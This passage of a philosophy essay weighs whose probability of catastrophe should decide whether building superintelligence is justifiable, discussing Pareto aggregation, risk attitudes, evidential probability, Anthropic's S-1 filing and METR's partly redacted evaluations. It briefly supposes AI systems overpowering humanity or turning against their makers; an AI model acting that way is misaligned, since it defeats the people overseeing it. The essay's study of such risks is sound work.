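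A historical objection is that Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, when most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is "not at all clear" that conformity would have made history go better, but they reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have had too little independence for other reasons. A forum post called *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses their admission to defend acting alone. For extinction, a further reply is that any historical record we can consult comes from a world that survived, so it can't show how often gambles with everyone's lives succeed.

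### A one-sided rule

Perhaps a developer's credence should count only when it is high. On this one-sided version, a developer who believes the risk is above break-even may not proceed, whatever anyone else thinks, but one who believes it is below still has to pass some other test. Confidence would then no longer excuse either shipowner. This version also fits how we treat testimony, since we usually give more weight to an admission against the speaker's interests than to a reassurance that serves them.

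The computer scientist Cal Newport comes close to this position in *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people. This is not okay*. Newport doesn't believe that agents powered by language models can, on their own, become superintelligent and create an existential risk, but still thinks readers should be angry at companies whose leaders expect the technology to "either heal the world or destroy it" and who build it anyway.

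That reaction seems reasonable, but it may be a reaction to the developers' attitude rather than to anyone's prospects. Suppose a vaccine maker is convinced, against all the trial data, that the vaccine kills a quarter of the children who receive it, and sells it anyway for the money. The seller is behaving appallingly, but stopping the sale for the children's sake would still be a mistake, because the vaccine is good for them. The one-sided version shows that this seller can't justify the sale to the children's parents, but not what the children's chances are.

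A rule based on developers' own probabilities also gives them a reason not to estimate the risk. A company that publishes an estimate of 25% fails the test immediately, but it could have gone on to the next test by making no estimate. In an Axios interview that Scribner quotes, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said "we are just sailing in unknown waters". No one can infer a probability from that remark, so the rule would need a provision for cases where the developer's probability is unavailable.

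A developer that puts the risk at 25% might try to defend itself by citing other people's 0.4%. The defence is legitimate if the developer has changed its mind. For example, if it gives the other forecasters equal weight by averaging the two figures, its own estimate falls to 12.7%, below the 20% threshold. If it still believes 25% after taking the other forecasters into account, it thinks they are wrong, and it is like a shipowner who believes the ship is rotten but cites a surveyor's certificate. It can't sincerely tell the person with 40 years left that it did what it believed was best for them. It also has to explain why it cites 0.4% rather than one of the published estimates above 50%.

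The norm of complying in action can allow a developer to proceed on a probability it does not believe. A developer could believe the risk of catastrophe is 25%, argue for that figure before a fair public body, lose, and proceed on the body's verdict. The developer would not be picking the most convenient probability, because the public body chose it. If anything justifies the launch, it is the body's authority and the quality of its estimate.

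### Less careful rivals

Developers who believe the risk is high often reply that if they abstained, somebody less careful would do the work. Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* calls the passage to powerful AI "inevitable", and if that is right, a world without the technology is not an option. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share prospectus, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic won't slow down on its own and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves AI that improves itself.

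The example from the break-even calculation shows how the reply can work. Suppose the careful developer's system carries a 25% risk and a rival's would carry 35%. The person with 40 years left can expect 37.5 years if the careful developer builds, 32.5 if the rival builds instead, and 40 if nobody builds. Write r for the probability that the rival builds if the careful developer abstains. Abstaining then gives the person an expected 40 − 7.5r years. When r is above one third, this is less than 37.5, so the person is better off if the careful developer builds, even though they would be better off still if nobody did.

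This assumes that the careful developer displaces the rival. If both build and the risks are independent, the chance of surviving both is about 49%. The person can then expect 24 years, which is worse than if the rival alone builds. A careful company might also speed up its rivals by competing with them, or slow them down by making its own systems safer and sharing the methods.

Someone still has to supply the probabilities for this comparison. There are at least three, the two risks and r, and the developer has an interest in each. Building is better for the person if r is 80%, as the developer might estimate, but abstaining is better if r is 10%, as the person might estimate. Two companies could each believe that its own system carries a 25% risk and the other's 35%. Each would then be justified, relative to its own beliefs, in racing the other, though at least one would be wrong about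 whose system is less risky.

### What a company believes

So far we have assumed that "the developer" has a single credence, as an individual might. It is harder to assign one to a company, because its employees can disagree. Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at between 10% and 25%, Evan Hubinger puts extinction within ten years at over 10%, and other employees no doubt disagree with both. In September 2026, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* asked how the lawyers preparing Anthropic's and OpenAI's share offerings would word such a risk for investors, and included a mock version.

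Anthropic's wording became public on October 26 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, quotes the central warning that, without enough safeguards, advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse or weaponise them or let them act with a high degree of autonomy. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic acknowledges this concern "within our organization". The company also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

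The risk section is unusually long. It runs to 69,800 words by the count in Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, against 15,600 in Meta's, and Ortutay contrasts its 93 pages with the 38 that SpaceX, a rival, needed for its own risks. Anthropic admits in it that the capabilities of its models may outrun its ability to develop and test safety measures. Mowshowitz is less impressed, finding that existential risk appears only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic plays the danger down "quite a lot". (These quotations and counts are from the October version. Anthropic added text on AI safety in an amendment a week later, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.)

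None of the warnings that Ortutay, Nolan and Mills quote gives a probability of extinction. "Could pose existential risks" is true whether the probability is 0.4% or 25%. The length of the section also reveals little about how likely the company thinks extinction is, because shareholders can sue over omitted risks, which gives its lawyers a reason to list even remote ones. Much of the text concerns harm to the business, because companies write these sections to tell investors how they might lose money. Those losses may not affect the prospects of the person with 40 years left, who may not own any shares.

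One could instead calculate a company's credence from those of its members, but the result depends on the method. Suppose one of two directors thinks there is a 90% chance that the system will be able to overpower humanity and a 10% chance that it would try if it could. The other reverses these figures, so each puts the risk at 9%. If the board averages their answers to each question and then multiplies the averages, it gets 50% × 50%, or 25%, which is above the person's threshold even though both directors' own estimates are well below it.

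The staff's average estimate would also depend on who stays. If nine members of a ten-person safety team put the risk at 10% and one puts it at 50%, their mean is 14%, which is above the break-even probability of about 12% for the child with 75 years left. If the most worried member resigns in protest, as Jacob Coxon did from Anthropic, the mean falls to 10%. The project would then be justifiable to the child by the team's average estimate, even though it is no safer.

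## Using the affected people's own probabilities

A developer's confidence doesn't make anyone else safer, so perhaps the probability should come from the people at risk. On this view, a project is justifiable to a person if it improves their prospects given their own estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Suppose two neighbours each have 40 years left to live and a break-even probability of 20%. If one puts the risk at 5% and the other at 25%, the project is justifiable only to the first.

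The view is attractive because people normally have the last word on risks to their own lives. A surgeon who thinks an operation is worth a 5% risk of death must not perform it on a patient who disagrees. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, discusses an account on which I treat you paternalistically if I act for your sake without treating your will as authoritative about what I should do for you. A developer who launches a system for your benefit, overriding your own estimate of the danger, seems to do this.

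The view is also linked to hypothetical consent. Nobody can ask eight billion people for permission, but a self-interested person would presumably have agreed to a project that improves their prospects by their own estimate. Frick's vaccine chooser can tell people only that the choice was best for them given what the chooser knew, while the developer could add that they thought so themselves.

But a surgeon can operate on one patient and not the next, whereas launching superintelligence would affect both neighbours. The view therefore has a clear implication for a shared risk only if everyone expects to gain.

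### Agreement for opposite reasons

Under the ex ante Pareto principle, one option is better overall than another if it gives everyone better prospects. Bradley (2022), in *Impartial Evaluation under Ambiguity*, distinguishes three readings of "better prospects". Prospects can be better according to each person's own preferences, in fact, or in the judgement of an impartial evaluator. Deferring to people's own probabilities requires the first reading, and Bradley argues against that reading with the example of a dispute about washing up.

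Jocelyn and Kit are choosing between two policies. Under policy A, Jocelyn washes up if it rains and Kit washes up if it stays dry. Under policy B, they swap. Jocelyn expects rain and Kit expects a dry day, so both prefer B because each thinks the other will wash up. Exactly one of them will wash up under either policy, so they both prefer B only because they expect different weather.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this spurious unanimity and argues that it has no moral weight. An impartial observer has to look at people's reasons for their preferences, because a bare preference is not a reason for the observer to favour anything. When those reasons contradict each other, the observer can't accept them all, and the Pareto principle gives no way to choose between them. Mongin's example is a bridge from a poor, traditional country to a rich neighbour.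 Some citizens want it because they expect it to end the old way of life. The others love that way of life, and want the bridge because they expect it to change very little.

An invented AI case has the same structure. Ruth is ill and has 5 years left, while Sam is young and has 60. They disagree about whether a project will produce superintelligence but agree about what would follow. Superintelligence would have a 30% chance of killing everyone at once and a 70% chance of adding ten years to each of their lives. If the project produces only better software, Sam gains a year from safer roads, and Ruth loses a year because the project has drawn scientists away from research on her disease.

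| | Years without the project | Expected years with superintelligence | Years with better software only | Own probability of superintelligence | Expected years by own belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 5 | 10.5 | 4 | 50% | 7.25 |
| Sam | 60 | 49 | 61 | 2% | 60.76 |

Ruth and Sam both want the project, Ruth because she expects superintelligence and Sam because he doesn't. The project is good for Ruth only if the probability of superintelligence is above about 15%, and good for Sam only if that probability is below about 8%. So at least one of them loses at any single probability, and both lose if the evidence supports 12%.

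Mongin shows that in the standard model of rational choice, any two people who have different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders will agree on infinitely many choices for opposite reasons.

Perhaps Ruth and Sam, as adults, should get what they both want, but that is a different principle. Broome (1991), in *Weighing goods*, calls the Pareto principle "an ill-begotten hybrid" because it links what people prefer to what is good. A democratic principle links people's preferences to what should happen, and another principle links what is good for each person to what is good overall. If Ruth and Sam vote for the project, their vote may give the developers permission to go ahead, but it doesn't show that the project improves anyone's prospects.

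### Why the theorems need shared probabilities

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that is often used to defend utilitarianism. It assumes that every individual maximises expected utility, that an impartial planner does too, and that the planner is indifferent between two options whenever all the individuals are. It follows that the planner's utility function is a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions. The individuals choose among lotteries with stated probabilities, so they all use the same probabilities even if their preferences differ.

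When people's beliefs differ, the Pareto principle can force the planner into a contradiction. Suppose Sam agrees to pay Ruth $70 if the project produces superintelligence, and Ruth agrees to pay Sam $30 if it doesn't. By their own probabilities, Ruth expects to gain $20 and Sam $28. Both would still accept the bet if a bookmaker charged each of them $1, but together they would then be $2 poorer whatever happened. A planner who values their dollars equally must therefore reject the bet, whatever probability the planner uses, while the Pareto principle requires the planner to approve it. If the planner weights their dollars unequally, the same conflict arises once the stakes are rescaled to match.

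In the general result Mongin describes, a planner who must be as rational as the individuals and respect their unanimous strict preferences can only copy one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. A stronger version of the unanimity principle, which also covers cases where some people are indifferent, leaves no solution. According to *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), spurious unanimity also underlies impossibility theorems about people whose probabilities are imprecise.

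Bradley responds by giving up the first reading of the principle. An impartial evaluator who uses the same probabilities to assess Ruth's and Sam's prospects avoids the contradiction, but then the prospects assigned to at least one of them don't match that person's own probabilities.

### Two repairs

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, restrict the Pareto principle to choices where everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. They describe two gentlemen who both want to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and dying at −5, so each must be more than five-sixths sure of winning. They can't both be right, and under the restricted principle a planner may ignore their agreement to fight.

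The restricted principle still determines how the planner forms beliefs. If everyone gives an event a probability of 50%, they are all indifferent between a prize if it happens and the same prize if it doesn't. The planner must then be indifferent too, and so must also give the event 50%. Gilboa and colleagues extend this reasoning to prove that the planner's probabilities and utilities must each be a weighted combination of the individuals'.

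With equal weights, the planner in the AI case puts the probability of superintelligence at 26%. At that probability, Ruth gains 0.69 years in expectation from the project and Sam loses 2.12, so the planner rejects a project that both of them want. Contractualists would reject it too, because Sam's loss is larger than Ruth's gain.

An example of Mongin's shows that averaging people's probabilities can go badly wrong even when they agree. Suppose 1% of the balls in an urn are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. Each is then asked how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn was even, meaning zero or two. Someone who drew a white ball thinks there is a 1% chance that the other person did too, and so answers 1%. If both answer 1%, both must have drawn white, so the number was certainly even, but the average of their answers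 is 1%. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes a related objection to the restricted principle, which can require the planner to follow a unanimous preference that everyone would reverse if they pooled their private information. For example, two people might both put the risk of an AI system at 1% while each knows of a safety failure that the other doesn't.

The other repair, proposed in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013), approves more options. It requires that everyone affected prefers the option given their own beliefs, and that they would all still prefer it under at least one shared belief. Suppose a founder gives her start-up a 90% chance of success, and an investor gives it 30%. If both would want the investment at either figure, it passes the test. A bet on the price of oil fails, because no shared probability would lead both sides to expect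 a profit.

Ruth and Sam's project passes the test, even though it looks like the oil bet because no probability of superintelligence suits them both. The test allows any shared belief, including the belief that superintelligence is certain to arrive and be safe, in which case both would gain ten years. Any AI project that everyone already wants and would benefit from if it succeeded also passes, even if the only beliefs that suit them all are absurd.

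A stricter version of the test, which Gilboa and colleagues attribute to Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, accepts only shared beliefs that are weighted averages of people's actual beliefs. Ruth and Sam both put the risk from superintelligence at 30%, so every weighted average of their beliefs does too, and the project fails the test. Gilboa and colleagues prefer the looser test partly because everyone's actual beliefs might be wrong. They designed the looser test for voluntary trades, and they regard averaging as the natural approach when a country must decide as a whole, for example about nuclear power. Building superintelligence is much more like the nuclear decision, because nobody can decline to take part.

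### The optimist and the pessimist

Suppose the person with 40 years left believes the risk of catastrophe is 1% because they read an advertisement falsely claiming that engineers can switch the system off at any time. The evidence supports a risk of 30%, at which the project gives them an expected 35 years, 5 fewer than they would have without it. If their own belief determines their prospects, the advertiser's lie makes the project justifiable to them.

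A ban on lying would not solve the problem, since people can also be too optimistic without anyone being at fault. The emigrants on Clifford's ship presumably thought it was sound, but the shipowner can't cite their confidence in his defence. An alternative is to use the probabilities affected people would hold if they knew everything the developers know and weighed it sensibly. This gives a better answer, but only because it replaces their actual opinions with the evidence.

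We still have some reason to respect optimists' choices. If a mountaineer knows that one climber in ten dies on a route, and insists on going out of misplaced faith in their own skill, we should probably let them. They have waived their own complaint, though the climb is as dangerous as before. But an optimist who welcomes superintelligence can't accept the risk on behalf of other people, such as a neighbour who puts it at 25%.

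Pessimists cause the opposite problem. Someone might believe, because of a dream, that a new weather-forecasting program has a 90% chance of killing everyone. If this person has 40 years left to live, they have a discounted complaint of 36 years, which is far stronger than anyone's interest in better forecasts. Under contractualism, this one person could therefore veto the program. Someone else might dream that everyone will die unless the program runs, and would then have an equally strong complaint against stopping it.

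The neighbour with the 25% estimate differs from the dreamers because several leading researchers give similar estimates and the neighbour can offer arguments that deserve an answer. But anyone who counts the neighbour's complaint and dismisses the dreamers' is already judging beliefs by how well the evidence supports them.

A person's own belief might still matter where the evidence leaves room for disagreement. If the evidence permits any estimate from 5% to 30%, a developer who uses 5% owes the neighbour some explanation of why that figure should override the neighbour's 25%. This gives personal belief a much smaller role than it had in the original view, and it doesn't help with people who have no credence at all, such as infants and the many adults who have never thought about the question.

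### Attitudes to risk

Two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about whether a gamble is worth taking. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory of such differences, which Mogensen explains. In an ordinary expectation, the project's 50 years count in proportion to their probability, 1 − q. In Buchak's theory they count in proportion to a function of that probability, which reflects the person's attitude to risk. For a cautious person who squares it, the project breaks even when

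50(1 − q)² = 40,

which gives a q of about 10.6% instead of 20%. Buchak suggests that a person can reasonably care about five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half, but not much more. With a function of the same kind and that degree of caution, the break-even probability is about 8%.

Buchak holds that when we choose for someone else, we should use that person's attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise the most cautious reasonable attitude. There are good grounds for deferring more to people's risk attitudes than to their factual beliefs. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler remark that "tastes cannot be wrong", and the same seems true of any attitude to risk within reasonable limits. If I override your belief that the risk is 1%, I am claiming to know better, and the evidence may support me. I can't defend overriding your caution that way if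 I admit that it is as reasonable as my boldness. Mogensen thinks this makes replacing your risk attitude with mine even harder to justify than ordinary paternalism. Richard Pettigrew, whose reply Mogensen discusses, also distinguishes probabilities from risk attitudes. He suggests that norms of evidence may settle the probabilities without giving the affected people any say, while the choice of risk attitude has to be justifiable to them.

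Deferring to people's risk attitudes is also less disruptive than deferring to their probabilities. Reasonable caution lowers the threshold in this example from 20% to about 8%, whereas people's probabilities of catastrophe range from almost zero to almost one. And Buchak's default risk attitude can be used for infants, for whom there is no comparable default belief.

Bradley's framework counts against this kind of deference, since its fairly weak assumptions imply that a prospect is equally good for everyone who faces it, whatever their attitude to risk. But Bradley is asking which prospects are better, while Mogensen argues that the case for deference rests on respect for persons, which fits contractualism better than theories based only on how good outcomes are. Mogensen also argues that deference can't extend to someone who will exist only if the project succeeds, because that person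 has no level of well-being in the outcomes where it fails, so we can't work out their prospects with any risk attitude.

Deferring to people's own probabilities doesn't resolve conflicts over a shared risk, even among people now alive. Suppose both neighbours come to agree that q is 15%. The bolder one, who goes by expected years, expects to gain 2.5 years from the project. The cautious one, who squares the probability of survival, values the project the same as 36 certain years, 4 fewer than without it. Neither has made a mistake, but the developer can't respect both attitudes.

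## Using the probability the evidence supports

Clifford's shipowner was at fault because his evidence did not support his confidence, and a dreamer's 90% deserves no weight for the same reason. If beliefs count only when the evidence supports them, we could drop the beliefs and set q by the evidential probability, the degree of confidence that the evidence supports. If all you know is that someone will draw a ball at random from an urn with 3 red balls out of 100, your evidence supports a 3% probability of red, however lucky you feel.

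For most risks, we can't calculate the probability by counting possible outcomes. In *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, Burri (2022) defines the probability of an event as the credence that a conscientious and statistically well-versed reasoner would have in light of the evidence. This reasoner spends significant time looking for relevant data, sets aside irrelevant or unreliable data, and works out what the rest implies for the case. On this definition, a company can't improve anyone's prospects just by becoming more optimistic. Two neighbours with the same evidence and the same years at stake have the same prospects, even if only one of them expects a catastrophe.

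### A doctor with three drugs

The usual argument for judging acts by the evidence starts from a case by the philosopher Frank Jackson, quoted in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (Mason, 2013). Jill is a doctor whose patient, John, has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. One drug is very likely to relieve it but won't cure it completely. Of two other drugs, one would cure John and the other would kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which.

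Smith (2011), in *The “Prospective View” of Obligation*, gives the numbers that the philosopher Michael Zimmerman attached to a version of the case. A complete cure is worth 50, a partial cure 40 and death −100. In this version the safe drug is certain to give a partial cure, so its expected value is 40. Each of the other drugs has an expected value of

0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (−100) = −25.

Most people think Jill should give John the safe drug. But she knows it isn't the best drug for him, because one of the others would cure him. If the right act were always the one with the best actual result, she would knowingly do wrong by choosing the safe drug. Some philosophers accept this. Mason mentions Fred Feldman, who insists that the right act in such a case is the one that would in fact turn out best.

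Jill's beliefs match her evidence in Jackson's case, so we can't use it to choose between evidence and belief. Zimmerman, in *Living with Uncertainty* (2008), separates them with a variant in which drug A would in fact be best for John, Jill believes B would be, and the evidence available to her favours C. Jill would get three answers from Parfit's three senses of "wrong", and Zimmerman objects that this is no help to someone who can prescribe only one drug. Zimmerman's own answer is C, on the view that, roughly, people ought to do what has the greatest expected value on the evidence available to them. Mason reaches a similar view, partly because a person's actual beliefs "could be crazy". Mason's standard is what a reasonable agent would believe, where a reasonable agent is good enough at estimating probabilities but not perfect.

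Smith thinks Zimmerman's argument fails because it relies on the premise that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong. Suppose Jill's evidence makes it 99.998% probable that the right act is always the one with the best actual result. She should still give John the safe drug, even though she is almost certain that doing so is wrong. Smith sees no good reason why a conscientious person could do what she is almost certain is wrong but not what she is certain is wrong.

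These arguments concern Jill's choice rather than John's prospects. John Oberdiek, a philosopher of law who also argues for judging risks by the evidence, pays more attention to the person exposed to the risk. His *Imposing Risk* (2017) argues that imposing a risk can wrong people even if no harm follows, because it takes away safe options they would otherwise have had. On this view, the emigrants would have a complaint against the shipowner even if they had arrived safely.

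Because people can share evidence, it also suits a theory based on justifiability to each person. Jill can show John the studies and let him check her reasoning, which he couldn't do if she told him only how confident she was.

### Whose evidence

That advantage disappears if John can't see the studies. In the AI case, q could depend on evidence the developer has, evidence that is public, or evidence someone could obtain by reasonable inquiry.

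Suppose the public evidence supports a 10% risk, but the developer's unpublished test results raise the figure to 30%. For the person with 40 years left, life expectancy with the project is 45 years at a 10% risk and 35 years at 30%. If only public evidence counted, the developer could justify launching a system despite having good reason to think it would reduce this person's life expectancy. So the developer's evidence has to count, at least when it raises the estimated risk.

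If a developer had to consider only the evidence it already had, it could keep its probability estimate low by not looking for problems. Burri's ideal reasoner does look for more evidence, but the search can be open-ended. Burri imagines a dog owner who wants to know the risk of walking a Pit Bull called Faustus. The owner roughly calculates from national statistics that there are about 1.4 accidents per million hours. Faustus belongs to a "dangerous" breed and lives in a crowded area, but he is good-natured and nearly always on a leash with an experienced handler. The owner could look for studies of each factor, guess how much each one multiplies the risk, or stay with the national average. Burri thinks it would be too demanding to expect ordinary people to collect new data themselves.

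An AI company can afford to run experiments, and its mistakes could kill everyone, so it is reasonable to expect more of it. Suppose the evidence supports a 10% risk. A further test has a one in three chance of finding a serious flaw, which would raise the risk to 28%. Otherwise the risk falls to 1%. If the developer launches without the test, the person can expect 45 years. If it tests first and launches only when it finds no flaw, the person can expect

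2/3 × 49.5 + 1/3 × 40 ≈ 46.3 years.

Launching at once is better for the person than never launching, but testing first adds another 16 months, minus whatever the person loses from the delay. A duty to investigate can therefore follow from comparing prospects, as long as we compare launching at once with testing first as well as with never launching.

### Evidence the developer withholds

Some people already have much more evidence about frontier AI than others. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic gave METR data on training and computing power, benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts, and interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about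 twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said the redactions removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its highest-level conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

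METR measured the pace of research, not the probability of catastrophe. The pace bears on q because faster progress leaves less time to solve safety problems. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, does discuss catastrophe, but its summary describes the risk in words rather than as a probability. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

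Outsiders can reach a different conclusion from insiders even when nobody lies to them. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. A confidential version that METR read gave a central estimate only slightly under 2. The company suspected that this was an overestimate but considered a figure above 2 plausible. Anyone who read only the public version therefore had reason to be more confident than the company that the speed-up was below 2.

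The best evidence is sometimes the hardest to publish. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic's explanation of an earlier jump in capability. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the jump to human research. It called the interviews its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly".

Alarming evidence counts against a project even if only the developer has seen it. It is harder to say whether a developer may rely on reassuring evidence that it withholds from the people at risk. Suppose the public evidence supports a 25% risk and the developer's secret tests lower it to 5%. If the tests are sound, the project gives a person with 40 years left an expected 47.5 years, and that person would lose 7.5 expected years if the project were stopped because the tests are secret. But the developer has to justify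 the project to this person, who has only the developer's word for the 5%.

How much that word is worth depends on how likely the developer would be to give it if the system were dangerous. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the system has a fatal flaw. The developer would always declare a sound system safe, but through optimism or self-interest it would also declare a flawed one safe 80% of the time. After hearing its assurance, the person should put the risk at

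(0.25 × 0.8) / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 1) ≈ 21%,

which is still above the break-even probability of 20%. Now suppose an independent evaluator sees the secret tests, and would clear 90% of sound systems but only 20% of flawed ones. After a favourable verdict from this evaluator, the risk is about 7%. The person has still not seen the tests, but now has good evidence that the project is worth the risk.

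A developer can rely on reassuring evidence it doesn't publish if someone competent and independent has examined the evidence and was free to announce any bad news, and if the developer has a good reason for the secrecy. Anthropic's reason may be good, since helping rivals go faster could raise the risk for everyone. But the secrecy also protects the company's commercial lead, so outsiders have grounds to want someone else to check that reason. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report, and he suggests that Congress should demand the full version.

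In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. If they offered only a high-level judgement, outsiders could hardly tell a good investigation from a bad one, and companies could get away with hiring friendly evaluators. Cotra adds that scientists outside the companies have different incentives, because a loss of control would harm them too and they gain much less from speed. The same is true of most people whose prospects are at stake.

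### Which past cases to count

Even if every developer published everything, someone would still have to turn the evidence into a number. The usual method is to look at how often similar things have happened, as an insurer does when it estimates a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers. The group of past cases is called a reference class. The same event belongs to many reference classes with different frequencies, which is known as the reference class problem.

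One possible reference class for AI is major new technologies. A list of 100 of them, from the steam engine to the nuclear reactor, would include none that has wiped out humanity. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to avoid inferring a probability of exactly zero from a short record. It adds one to the number of disasters and two to the number of cases, which gives 1/102, or about 1%.

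Another possible class is species that have lived alongside a newly arrived and much more intelligent one. In North America, about 70% of large mammal genera died out around the end of the last ice age, after people had spread across the continent. A base rate of 70% would make the project terrible for the person with 40 years left, while a base rate of 1% would make it very good.

Both classes have faults. A list of 1,000 technologies would lower the first figure to 0.1%, and no list made by living people can include a technology that killed everyone. Climate change may have contributed to the loss of the mammals, and mammoths did not design or train the humans who hunted them. We could narrow the class to technologies more intelligent than their makers, but that class would have no members.

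Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, accept that there is never a single correct reference class, but say that insurance and AI risk differ in degree. An insurer's estimate might shift by 20% with the choice of data, which they consider tolerable. But they think past extinctions, industrial revolutions and fatal accidents provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

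A loosely fitting reference class can still give an upper or lower limit on a risk. Burri describes Lisa, an experienced handler who walks a friendly, leashed Labrador in the countryside. Everything unusual about Lisa makes her safer than average, so the national average is an upper limit on her risk. It is neither an upper nor a lower limit for Faustus, because some of his characteristics raise his risk and others lower it. AI is more like Faustus. Unlike earlier technologies, it might act against its makers, which suggests a higher risk, but its makers can also test and retrain it, which suggests a lower risk than the mammals faced.

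### Whether the evidence supports exactly one number

People who agree on all the evidence and on the relevant past cases might still differ about q. *Uniqueness* is the view that a body of evidence supports exactly one credence in any given proposition, and *permissivism* is the view that it can support more than one.

Defenders of uniqueness argue that opinions would otherwise be arbitrary. If the same evidence made 5% and 25% equally reasonable, a developer could toss a coin to decide which to believe, and the result could determine whether eight billion people were exposed to the risk. Permissivists reply that reasonable people give different weight to things like simplicity and past experience, and that nobody has found a rule for setting the right weights.

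It is hard to find the probability that the evidence supports. The principle of indifference, for example, assigns equal probabilities to all possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. If the possibilities are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", catastrophe gets 50%. But we could also distinguish four possibilities: nobody builds superintelligence, it is built and does what people want, it turns against them and they stop it, or it kills everyone. Catastrophe then gets 25%, although the evidence hasn't changed.

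Permissivism can also go too far. Pure subjective Bayesianism requires only that a person's credences be consistent with one another, so it would allow even the dreamer's 90%. Burri rejects it for use in moral principles, quoting the philosopher Alan Hájek's complaint that it is "spectacularly permissive".

This dispute affects how to interpret the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, in which the two sides' medians were still 0.12% and 20% after eight weeks of argument. If uniqueness is true, at least one side misjudged the evidence or lacked some that the other had. If permissivism is true, both sides may have judged the evidence well, and it can't determine which of their figures should set a person's prospects.

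Thin evidence might instead support only a range, such as 0.1% to 25%. Burri comes close to this view, holding that an ideal reasoner who can't quantify everything that seems relevant would usually decline to give a number or even a narrow range. A permissivist could let a developer adopt 5% as its own reasonable estimate, but if the evidence supports only a range, the developer isn't entitled to any particular number within it.

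### The case against using numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk from AI at all. Their argument has six main premises:

1. Governments have to justify limits on people's freedom, and may not base them on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that acts on a probability must therefore be able to explain it to the public.
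2. A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic only by induction from past cases, by deduction from a theory, or by subjective judgement.
3. Induction fails because no past case is similar enough.
4. Deduction fails because there is no adequate theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids by recording thousands of small impacts and applying known physics, but AI risk depends on technological progress and governance, which nobody knows how to model in that way.
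5. Subjective judgements vary too much. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. The reasons they gave were mostly speculation.
6. Track records can't show whose judgement to trust.

The last premise rests on a calculation. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and a second does the same but never goes below 1%. The second will overstate a one in a million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet we would need about a hundred million forecasts to confidently tell the two apart by their scores under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another. Narayanan and Kapoor think this lets exaggerated estimates persist, especially since people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting it.

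However, the number of forecasts needed depends heavily on the size of the exaggeration. Under the more sensitive rule, it grows as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the lowest probability the forecaster will give. For someone who never went below 10%, about 10,000 forecasts would be enough. That is still impractical for one person, and someone who forecasts elections or wars well may not forecast AI well. The problem is worst for the smallest risks, while the dispute about the person with 40 years left is over whether q is above or below 20%.

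Other writers made similar arguments after Evan Hubinger's post in September 2026. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objects that the public will take a senior researcher's "10%" for an expert estimate. During the Covid pandemic, epidemiologists could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biological mechanisms, and Gold points out that forecasts of AI extinction have no comparable basis. Gold wants researchers to warn people about AI without giving a number.

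Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asks what the estimates are for. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by having them predict measurable outcomes with deadlines, but this doesn't work for predictions that everyone will die. Tetlock's latest project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, partly avoids this problem by having AI systems also forecast smaller disasters, which people can observe and perhaps learn from. The systems estimate the chance that AI kills about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

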